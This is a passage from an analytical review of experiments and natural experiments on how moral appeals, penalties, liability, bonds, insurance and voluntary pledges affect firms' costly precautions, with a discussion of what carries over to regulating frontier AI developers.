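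The moral messages raised the wages that firms reported over the next four months by 3.1%, compared with the neutral message. The effects of the four versions ranged from 2.4% to 3.8%, too close to rank. The photograph did not increase the effect, and the shortest version's effect lasted longest. A 60% chance of an audit raised reported wages by about 5%, and this effect lasted longer than that of the moral messages. It brought in $764 per message, about 50% more than the $497 from the best moral message.

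Doerrenberg and colleagues found that, after costs, moral messages returned an average of $351 each and deterrent messages $298, across all the messages of each kind. Audits are expensive, and a low chance of being audited didn't deter firms for long. A government that can't make a serious threat might therefore do as well with a moral appeal.

Doerrenberg and colleagues describe the firm's choice with a short formula. The amount of wages a firm hides is

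*E* = (1 − *p*)(*t* − *τ*) / (2*sβ*)

where *p* is the chance of an audit as the firm sees it, *t* is the payroll tax rate and *τ* is the profit tax rate. The profit tax matters because a firm can't deduct wages it never reported. The moral part is *sβ*. Here *β* is how much the firm minds cheating, and *s*, between 0 and 1, is how much that thought is on the manager's mind. Doerrenberg and colleagues assumed that a message could raise *s* but would leave *β* alone. On this view a moral appeal reminds managers of a value they already hold, which would explain why the effect faded after a few months. The formula also led them to expect a larger effect from the longer versions, and there they were wrong.

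The formula may also help explain why even a 60% chance of an audit had a fairly small effect. In a survey at the time of the trial, firms put their chance of some kind of inspection at 47% on average, though the true figure was about 6% a year. Raising *p* from 0.47 to 0.60 should cut hidden wages by about a quarter. The surveyed firms guessed that 23% of wages in their industry went unreported, so reported wages should rise by about 7%, close to the 5% rise that followed. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because about 40% of respondents left the survey's slider near the middle, and because messages announcing low odds also had a temporary effect, although the same arithmetic implies they should have reassured people.

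The simplest of several possible explanations for the different results in the two countries is the size of the trials. The main Bulgarian analysis compared about 5,500 firms in each moral group with about 5,500 others, while the Israeli groups had about 730 firms each. If Israeli firms' figures fluctuated as much as Bulgarian ones, Ariel's trial could have reliably detected only effects of roughly 5% or more, and could easily have missed a 3% effect like the one in Bulgaria.

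The threats also differed, because a company that hears about new auditing methods can't tell how likely an audit is, whereas a Bulgarian firm with a 60% chance of a visit could expect one. Cash wages may also be unusually easy to correct, since a firm just reports more of what it already pays. Doerrenberg and colleagues know of two other trials of moral appeals to firms, both on value added tax, which found very little effect.

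The choice of comparison group doesn't explain the difference. Ariel compared his letters with no letter, which should have made them look more effective, because the EPA's trial suggests that any official letter gets some firms to act.

The Bulgarian result also has a weakness. After sending the messages, the tax authority discovered that many firms shared an email address, often because they used the same accountant, who might have received several conflicting messages. Doerrenberg and colleagues excluded those firms from their main analysis, though they had not planned to. When the firms are included, the results are similar but sometimes smaller.

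### Persuading managers to spend money

Every letter discussed so far came from an authority that could punish the recipient. An engineer who wants a company to delay a product usually can't punish it and can only argue for the delay. In *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices?*, Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021) tested arguments made without a threat of punishment on people who work in business and government.

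The researchers recruited 210 professionals online, 71% of them from the United Kingdom. According to *Encouraging Sustainability*, the researchers' account in their business school's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group watched videos and read arguments that protecting the environment pays. Another saw the argument that companies have a responsibility to society and nature, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then rated their motivation to promote sustainability at work and decided whether a hypothetical company should make various green investments, which differed in cost, environmental benefit and effect on the company's reputation.

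The professionals who had seen the business case expressed no stronger motivation or intention to act than those who had seen the responsibility argument, although the professionals thought the business case would engage companies more effectively. Those who had seen it were also no keener on investments that would make money and improve reputation, where one would expect a business case to help most. When an investment would lose money and bring no reputational benefit, their support fell much further than that of either other group.

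That result matters for costly safeguards. A campaigner who has spent a year telling executives that safety is good business may find it harder to persuade them to adopt a precaution that isn't good for business. But the participants were spending an imaginary company's money, and there were only about 70 people in each group. The responsibility argument also did not make participants more enthusiastic about engaging companies, and those who received it rated that task as harder than the other groups did.

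In *Non‑monetary narratives motivate businesses to engage with climate change*, Luederitz, Animesh and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on Facebook rather than in a survey. They interviewed 13 Canadian business owners who had acted on climate change, most of whom had mixed motives, and had copy editors write three versions of each story. In one the owner acted for money, in another out of concern for the environment or other people, and in the third for the satisfaction of meeting a challenge. For ten days in 2021 they showed summaries of the stories to Facebook users whose interests suggested they ran small businesses. The stories without the money motive drew 55% more response than those with it.

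These people didn't know they were in an experiment, which is an advantage over Rode and colleagues' survey. However, the experiment only measured clicks on the link to the full story. Only about 0.57% of viewings led to a click, and Facebook could not confirm that the people clicking owned a business. Being curious about a stranger's reasons is also quite different from changing one's own company. The stories about personal achievement were not moral appeals, so the 55% doesn't measure the effect of morality alone.

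Neither experiment involved an employee trying to persuade a particular boss. Mayer and colleagues studied that situation with three surveys and one experiment. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled a time when they had raised a social issue with a superior. In the other, which involved 176 people, employees reported how they had argued and managers reported how successful the employees had been. Mayer and colleagues found that moral language works best when it fits the company's values, and that it was less effective when the issue didn't fit them. For instance, managers of a water utility would be easier to recruit to a campaign for clean drinking water than managers of a paper mill.

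Survey results like these can make an argument look effective when the boss was simply receptive. Employees probably save their moral language for managers they expect to listen, and may remember their successes better than their failures. The experiment reduces this problem because Mayer and colleagues gave participants written scenarios in which the researchers, rather than employees, chose the language. Its result agreed with the surveys, which makes the role of fit more believable, although participants reading a scenario had no real budget at stake.

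Mayer and colleagues also asked why the moral language worked. Managers seemed to act because they expected to feel guilty if they didn't, and the researchers found no similar support for the idea that managers acted because they felt inspired to help others. If guilt is the motive, a moral appeal would have to make managers feel responsible without making them feel accused, and the lapsed contractors in California may have felt accused.

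### Do threats and profit arguments crowd out moral motives?

If crowding out occurs, people in an experiment who hear a profit argument should do less than people who hear nothing, at least when there is no profit to be had. Rode and colleagues found this pattern and favour crowding out as the explanation.

The pattern has other possible explanations. The business case may have reminded participants that a company's job is to make money, and they may have answered as they thought a good executive would. Or they may have applied the standard the researchers had just given them and rejected investments that failed it. In both cases, participants would care about the environment as much as before. Which explanation is right makes little immediate difference to someone trying to win approval for an expensive safeguard, but a change in what people treat as relevant is probably easier to reverse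 than a change in what they care about.

Penalties look less harmful. Lapsed contractors are a good group for testing crowding out, because they had complied before and many were presumably willing to do so again. When the EPA added an inspection warning to its letter, 9.6% of them renewed, compared with 10.0% of those sent the plain letter. Short and colleagues take this as a reason to worry less that threats destroy goodwill. However, the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a drop of two percentage points. The plain letter also mentioned penalties, so any damage from the first mention of a fine would have lowered both renewal rates.

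The business case in the same trial did reduce renewals, from 10.0% to 5.7%. Perhaps contractors who had regarded the certificate as a duty began to see it as a condition of working for Home Depot, which they could choose not to meet. That would be crowding out, but renewals could also have fallen because the letter looked like an advertisement, and the trial can't distinguish between the two explanations.

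These results don't settle whether to use both arguments together. In INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers recommend using the business case to interest executives and the responsibility argument to cover cases where sustainability costs money, but none of their three groups received both. The EPA's moral letter combined a moral appeal with a mention of penalties, and it did no better than the mention of penalties alone. It was a single paragraph about a certificate, so I'd treat the result as weak evidence against assuming that two arguments work better than one.

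### How far this carries to AI developers

Nearly all the firms in the letter trials were small. Ariel excluded Israel's 500 largest companies by revenue and all listed companies, and the Bulgarian sample excluded about 25,000 larger companies. The bigger firms in the Bulgarian sample responded most, which is some reason to doubt that only tiny businesses react to letters. But a frontier AI developer has lawyers who can work out how likely a regulator is to act. Short and colleagues expect sophisticated companies to respond differently to a threat, especially if there are no inspectors to enforce it.

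The largest effect in any of these experiments came from telling people about a rule. Leading AI developers already know the rules and the risks, since they employ people to keep track of the law and write at length about the dangers of their own models. Their executives have also heard both the moral and the commercial argument for safety many times. The experiments measured responses just after a new message, and the Bulgarian firms drifted back towards their old habits within months.

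Complying also took little effort or money. A contractor had to fill in a form, and a typical Bulgarian firm that responded reported a few percent more in wages. A developer that holds back a finished model may give up far more. If an appeal persuades one more contractor in a hundred to file an application, that is poor evidence that a similar appeal would persuade a company to accept such a large loss.

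All three letter trials also asked firms to obey an existing law. Much of what campaigners want from AI companies goes beyond any law, so they can't cite a penalty or a legal duty. That rules out the argument that did best in California. Moral appeals could be weaker without a law behind them, because the company can reply that it is doing nothing illegal, or stronger, because the discussion is about people getting hurt rather than paperwork. If Short and colleagues are right about procedural rules, a moral appeal should be better at persuading a company to hold back a dangerous model than to file a report on time.

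The experiments on managers come closer to the choice an AI company faces because they include investments that cost money and bring no return, but nobody in the experiments had to pay. Researchers cannot simply repeat the EPA's trial on frontier developers, because there are far too few of them. Short and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 3,763 contractors in each group to detect a difference of three percentage points. A large developer could run a trial on its own managers, with real budgets and launch dates, if it were willing to assign managers at random to hear the case for waiting.

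## Statistical studies of liability and insurance

Researchers can't randomly assign liability to companies, but courts and legislatures sometimes change the rules for some firms and not others. Economists call this a *natural experiment*. They measure how much the affected firms changed, then subtract how much similar, unaffected firms changed over the same years. If leaks fall by three per hundred petrol stations in a state with a new law and by one per hundred in a neighbouring state without it, they attribute a fall of two per hundred to the law. The method assumes that leaks would have changed by the same amount in both states without the law, which nobody can check directly.

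These studies measure the effects of liability and insurance rather than the effects of arguments. They also follow firms for years and measure outcomes that are closer to actual harm than certificates or clicks are.

### When a court took liability away

The US Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have shut. The average cleanup costs $43m, which can be more than the subsidiary that ran the site is worth. The law didn't make clear when the government could collect the rest from the parent company, and the federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states, disagreed. In some regions a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have done so. In others it had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court chose a narrow rule for the whole country in *United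 States v. Bestfoods*. A parent would be liable as the site's operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself, not if it had just supervised the subsidiary in the ordinary way.

The ruling shielded parent companies in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups, which were about equal in size, matching plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants in the first group increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to plants in the second.

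The plants had cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and processes that prevent waste, and they weren't producing more. Cheap measures such as better record-keeping continued as before. Akey and Appel found the increase in pollution mainly among subsidiaries with weak finances, where a parent's liability would have mattered, and among those whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental bills to pay. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts this pattern. Investors seem to have understood it too, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the court heard the case.

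The data are the main reason to doubt this result. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, so the result depends on a minority of plants. Plants also report their own emissions, and a plant with less to fear from Superfund has less reason to hide what it buries, so some of the increase could be better reporting. But false reports carry penalties, and an audit found that plants' figures were within 3% of the surveyors' in most industries. The drop in prevention work also suggests that at least some of the extra waste was real.

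A separate federal law still regulated waste at operating plants, so the ruling removed only one of several restraints. That may be why the increase looks small for the loss of such a large liability. Some managers may also have kept up their precautions because they thought it was right, but if so, their convictions didn't make up for the missing liability everywhere.

### Making drillers prove they could pay

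Texas made a change in the opposite direction. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, but the smallest fifth of Texan operators each took in less than about $27,000 a year. A firm that small could pump a well dry, go out of business and leave the well to the state as an "orphan".

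A law passed in June 2001 required all drilling operators to post a bond, a guarantee that someone else would pay if they didn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on an operator's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. From March 2002, operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators couldn't delay the bond by choosing a later month.

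*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) reports the share of firms in the industry that went out of business each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds phased in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
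| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

When Texas introduced a new bond rule for drillers, many small firms left, including those with the worst environmental records, while the largest hardly reacted. Texas lost an additional 7.5% of its operators that year compared with Louisiana, which had a similar industry but no new bond rule and saw no such jump in departures.

Most of their production continued under larger firms with cleaner records. Among the better leases held by smaller firms, 12.8% changed hands that year, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Some expensive production stopped, but it may never have been worth the environmental harm.

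Boomhower found that firms leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease than before. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% per active rig. Large drillers' violations barely changed.

The blowout figure is the least secure. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to individual firms, so the study can't show that the drillers who had to buy bonds were the ones who stopped having blowouts. Blowouts fell by 51% relative to Louisiana. Boomhower also counted violations and blowouts from the month the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Firms may have been preparing for the requirement, or something else may have changed, although the state's other new rules in those two years were mostly procedural.

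Accidents among Texan drillers fell partly because some firms became more careful and partly because the law drove out firms that couldn't afford to. The accident figures alone don't separate these effects. Moral or commercial arguments could not easily have driven those firms out, because many were viable only as long as someone else would pay for the damage.

Firms that can pay a liability can also avoid it by selling it to a firm that can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined sales of oil and gas wells in Texas and three other states between 1992 and 2023. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and that wells with little left to produce tend to pass to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points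 less likely to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner.

That comparison is weaker than Boomhower's because firms choose which wells to sell. Small firms also have a legitimate reason to buy poor wells, since their lower running costs let them keep those wells producing for longer. Even so, a large company won't necessarily behave well just because it has a lot to lose.

### Private insurers and leaking fuel tanks

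A bond ensures there is money to pay for damage. Insurance can also reward a firm for preventing damage, and the best evidence of this comes from petrol stations in the American Midwest.

Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they have at least $1m of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide this cover. The funds charged every station the same, however likely its tanks were to leak, and by the mid-1990s those in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund in 1995, which left station owners to buy private insurance.

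*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana. In Michigan, annual leaks per 100 operating stations fell from 8.8 in the early 1990s to 5.8 after the switch to private insurance. They fell from 5.7 to 4.5 in Illinois and from 4.2 to 3.3 in Indiana. The paper credits private insurance with cutting Michigan's leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, which saved about $400m in cleanup costs.

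The premiums may explain why owners acted. Private insurers charged more to cover old steel tanks because most leaks come from such tanks corroding. A Michigan station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, which cost the owner about $2,700 on Yin and colleagues' assumptions. An owner in Illinois faced the same cost but saved nothing on insurance. The Michigan owner therefore had a financial reason to replace the tanks, even without caring about groundwater or believing a leak was likely.

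About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout and leaked less. The rest came from closures, because the stations that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leaks, though the share that closed was no larger than in Illinois. As in Texas, the policy changed how firms behaved and which ones survived.

Owners may also have become less willing to report leaks, since private insurers could raise their premiums or refuse to cover them. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day, but they can't rule it out. Michigan's stations also started with nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, so they had more room to improve, and a 1998 federal deadline for protecting old tanks against corrosion may have affected them more. Yin and colleagues call for similar studies of the nine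 other states that have since closed their funds.

The study also compares two kinds of insurance with each other. It shows that pricing by risk works better than a public fund that charges everyone the same, which gives owners about as little reason to be careful as any arrangement could. It doesn't show that insured stations are more careful than uninsured ones that would have to pay for their own leaks. The Texan evidence comes closer, because most small drillers there had previously been able to avoid paying for damage they caused.

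### When manufacturers stop selling

The small drillers' departure was probably good for Texas, but the case of vaccines is different. In the early 1980s, American parents began to sue the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. Later research largely did not support the link, but courts had to deal with the claims before that research was available.

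In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court described a surge in lawsuits over the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine. Manufacturers faced only nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and there were shortages when it had production problems in 1984.

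A vaccine manufacturer earns only the price of each dose, while most of the benefit goes to the vaccinated child and to people the child would otherwise have infected. If the manufacturer has to pay for injuries blamed on the vaccine, including some it didn't cause, leaving the market can be its best choice even when the vaccine does far more good than harm. Taking more care wouldn't have helped much, because a company can't prevent injuries its product doesn't cause.

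Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now claim compensation from a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, without proving that anyone was at fault. The law also restricts their right to sue. These changes kept manufacturers in business, but as with the fund in Illinois, what a manufacturer contributes doesn't depend on its own safety record, so regulators have to do more to keep vaccines safe.

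The vaccine case is the history of one product, with no comparison group. The economist Amy Finkelstein came closer to a statistical test by studying three policies, including the 1986 law, that encouraged the use of existing vaccines. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies did not concern liability, so we can't tell from this figure how much the protection from lawsuits contributed.

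Galasso and Luo's study has a better comparison. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and still had money. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. DuPont and other large suppliers earned very little from implants, and many stopped supplying implant makers altogether, including those whose products had caused no trouble.

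Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 36% after 1990 relative to patenting of other medical devices, even with jaw and breast implants excluded. Foreign firms, which sold to many of the same patients but could get materials elsewhere, cut back less than American firms. This suggests that the loss of supplies caused at least part of the fall, and that a general loss of confidence in implants among patients and doctors doesn't explain all of it. DuPont's patenting of polymers didn't fall.

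In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability unless they had helped design or make the implants. Patenting recovered gradually after another four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost patients and the industry at least $4.1bn a year. They did not measure how many injuries those devices would have caused, so the net effect is unknown.

Liability fell on DuPont, which could pay but had little control over the danger. It hadn't designed the jaw implant and couldn't test every device that used its polymer, so its easiest precaution was to stop supplying the implant industry. Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI, where a few large suppliers serve many small firms. A developer facing heavy liability for medical uses of its model might refuse to serve hospitals, including those with sensible uses for it.

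Suing the company that made the faulty product seems to do less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category as the product at issue. Other firms in the category also slowed down, but by less. There was no slowdown in other categories or in patenting, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer, in that a smaller share of their reported problems involved death or injury.

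Lawsuits tend to follow bad products, and a firm with a bad product may slow down for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. To account for this, Galasso and Luo studied two things that changed the chance of a lawsuit without changing the device. One was a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that protected devices which had passed the strictest federal review. The other was a reporting system that kept some injury reports out of the regulator's public database for two decades. Both analyses supported the main result. The second also suggests that liability works less well when victims and their lawyers can't find out what went wrong.

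Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo discuss found that, on average, greater liability was associated with more research and more patents, presumably because firms were looking for safer designs. The claim that liability generally stops innovation therefore has little support. Liability seems to stop innovation when a supplier's potential losses are very large compared with its profits from the product and it can't do much to prevent them. An AI company that can test and modify its own model is in a better position than DuPont was, at least for harms that the tests can reveal.

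### Cyber insurance and the problem of learning

Insurance against hacking may be the closest precedent for insuring AI, because the technology changes quickly and many losses are caused deliberately. When losses from ransomware surged around 2020, insurers began to demand particular safeguards, and either rejected applicants without them or charged higher premiums. The best known safeguard is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Insurers also asked for secure backups and software that detects intruders.

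How well a condition of this kind works depends on how well the insurer can check it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack on the company, Travelers concluded that the authentication protected only its firewall and not its servers. The two sides agreed to void the policy. The requirement had not changed the company's defences, and Travelers learned this only after the attack.

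It is hard to tell whether these requirements have reduced losses overall. Insurers tightened their terms for nearly everyone at about the same time, so there is no equivalent of Illinois to compare with. Payouts fell relative to premiums after 2021, but premiums had risen steeply, which would improve that ratio even if no attacks were prevented. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication for all their remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only about 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. These companies are probably careful in other ways too, so the effect of multi-factor authentication itself may be smaller.

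Liability can also stop firms from learning how a failure happened. After a security breach, a company often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators, so that it can claim the findings are confidential legal advice and keep them from people who might sue. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) and found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who could see the findings, even inside the company. Insurers could also have trouble getting them.

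Interviews can't show how many later attacks this secrecy made possible, but the company clearly has an incentive to avoid writing down everything it did wrong. Such a list would help its engineers, its insurer and the next company that hackers target, but plaintiffs could also use it against the company.

In medicine, the Closed Claims Project pooled records of closed malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. They want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, and to encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. The group includes several insurers and brokers who want to sell AI cover, though the report is fairly blunt about how badly the market works.

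Most insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is "silent cover", meaning an older policy that neither mentions AI nor excludes it. The insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced, and customers get no discount for safer systems. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses altogether.

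In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff drew a pessimistic lesson from the history of cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, but only if insurers cooperate much earlier than they did on hacking risks.

### Conditions for regulation by insurance

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only if two conditions are met. First, the firm must already be taking too little care, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to the insurer, such as the prospect of bankruptcy or an overconfident founder. Second, the insurer must be able to prompt enough extra care to outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages.

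Liability requires a defendant who can pay, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that nobody will have to pay for. Texas had to make bonds compulsory because many of its drillers could escape liability through bankruptcy. The implant cases suggest that the party who pays should also be able to make the product safer. The insurer must stay solvent too, which is relatively easy with fuel tanks because they leak one at a time. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

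Tank insurers could learn a great deal about risk from a tank's age and construction, which an owner could state on a form. AI has no equally simple indicator. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set premiums partly by testing the system itself, much as companies hire friendly hackers to probe their networks. Such testing is sensible for a customer-service agent that handles refunds, but it is harder for dangers that appear only in rare circumstances.

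Insurers need claims data that stay relevant. Michigan had thousands of gas stations, with several leaks a year for every hundred of them, and steel corrodes at much the same rate from one decade to the next. AI changes much faster. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, so even excellent records of last year's claims would describe systems that few people still use. Insurers that cover hacking have the same problem, since in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

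The Travelers case shows that an insurer may not be able to rely on a signed form. To inspect a frontier developer properly, an insurer would need permission to examine its safeguards before an accident and people who understand them. It would also need some protection from competitors that ask fewer questions, because the developer could otherwise switch to one of them.

These conditions are easiest to meet where insurance is least necessary. Trout expects insurers to add little when a product harms its buyers, because they can already switch to another seller. He thinks insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties. But the strongest statistical evidence comes from leaking tanks and abandoned wells, which are common, local and fairly cheap to fix. Blowouts in Texas are the closest these studies come to a catastrophe, and the evidence on them is the weakest.

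Insurers have dealt with new dangers before they had long records of losses. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which developed safety standards for electrical products. Electrical fires were common enough that insurers could soon find out whether the standards worked. An insurer that gave an AI developer a discount for reducing the risk of a $10bn accident might wait decades to find out whether the developer's precautions worked, and would have to rely on expert judgment in the meantime.

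An insurer might prefer to refuse cover. Refusal was effective in Texas because a driller without a bond couldn't renew its licence. But where a firm can legally operate without insurance, an insurer that refuses cover doesn't reduce the danger and loses any influence it had over the firm.

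## Statistical studies of pledges, disclosure and purchasing rules

A government that wants safer products can ask companies for a pledge, make them publish what they are doing, or buy only from those that meet a standard, all without changing who can sue or making firms buy insurance. Trade associations and scientific journals have used similar tools without government involvement. These measures are usually less contentious than liability, but pledges in particular are hard to study because companies choose whether to sign.

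### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

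Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

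Simply comparing members with non-members would be misleading, since the two groups may have differed from the start. If clean companies join because keeping the promise takes them no extra effort, the members will look good even if the programme changes nothing. Dirty companies may also join so that, after an accident, they can point to their membership as evidence that they were following accepted practice. The same problem affects any comparison between AI developers that signed a safety pledge and those that didn't.

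King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined both who joined and what happened next, using reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. For each line of business and each year, they then worked out how much a plant of a given size would be expected to emit. A plant's relative emissions were

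*RE* = *E* − *E*\*

where *E* is what the plant released, weighted by toxicity, and *E*\* is the expected amount. A positive figure means that the plant was dirtier than similar plants.

Companies with positive figures were more likely to be members. Large companies, companies with well-known names and companies that made mostly chemicals were also more likely to be members, and these three groups had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly.

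The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on few changes in membership, which grew only from 130 companies to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

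The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members, which would mean the pledge did some good in a way its designers did not intend.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's self-regulation programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise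 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, through its 33/50 programme, the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and 50% by the end of 1995. It offered no payment for joining and threatened no penalty for refusing. Few companies joined, but according to Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, those that did were responsible for a large share of the pollution.

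Researchers have disagreed about the results for more than 20 years. An early study by Khanna and Damon found that participants cut their emissions more than other firms did. According to Innes and Sam (2008) in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that this effect disappears after controlling for changes that affected every firm in a given year. Emissions were falling across American industry at the time, so a study that ignores this trend overstates the programme's effect.

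Companies signed the pledge, but individual plants took part. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) therefore studied plants instead of whole firms. According to an EPA review (2016), their two studies found little evidence that taking part made a difference. Vidovic and Khanna also found, in *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, that a company's dirtier plants were more likely to participate. A company that wants to keep a promise cheaply would probably start with those plants, since they are likely to have easy improvements left.

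*Inducing pollution prevention adoption* is more favourable, estimating that participants were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution-prevention practices, and that participants that adopted them cut their releases of the targeted chemicals by 52%. These results don't necessarily contradict the others, because a pledge could reduce releases at plants where it leads to a change in the production process, yet have no detectable effect on participants as a group if many signed and changed little.

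The programme ended in 1995, so it also offers evidence on whether good behaviour outlasts a pledge. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* followed about 12,000 plants until 2013. While the programme ran, participants did more to avoid creating waste and to recycle or treat it. After it ended, only the extra recycling and treatment continued, with a shift towards treatment. This may be because avoiding waste takes continued attention from managers, whereas a treatment system keeps running once a company has paid for it.

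It is also unclear whether companies joined for moral reasons. Innes and Sam found evidence that companies joined to get better treatment from regulators, deter boycotts and prevent new rules. The EPA's review points out that this complicates every comparison between participants and non-participants. The threat of regulation applies to all polluters, including those that don't sign, so if it makes everyone cut emissions, the two groups will eventually look the same. A study would then find that the pledge had no effect, even though the threat of regulation had reduced emissions substantially.

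### Secure by Design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a similar pledge for software companies in May 2024. The *Secure by Design Pledge*, which isn't legally binding, asks them to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and the removal of default passwords. Companies that make measurable progress are supposed to publish how they did so, and those that don't are encouraged to tell CISA what they tried.

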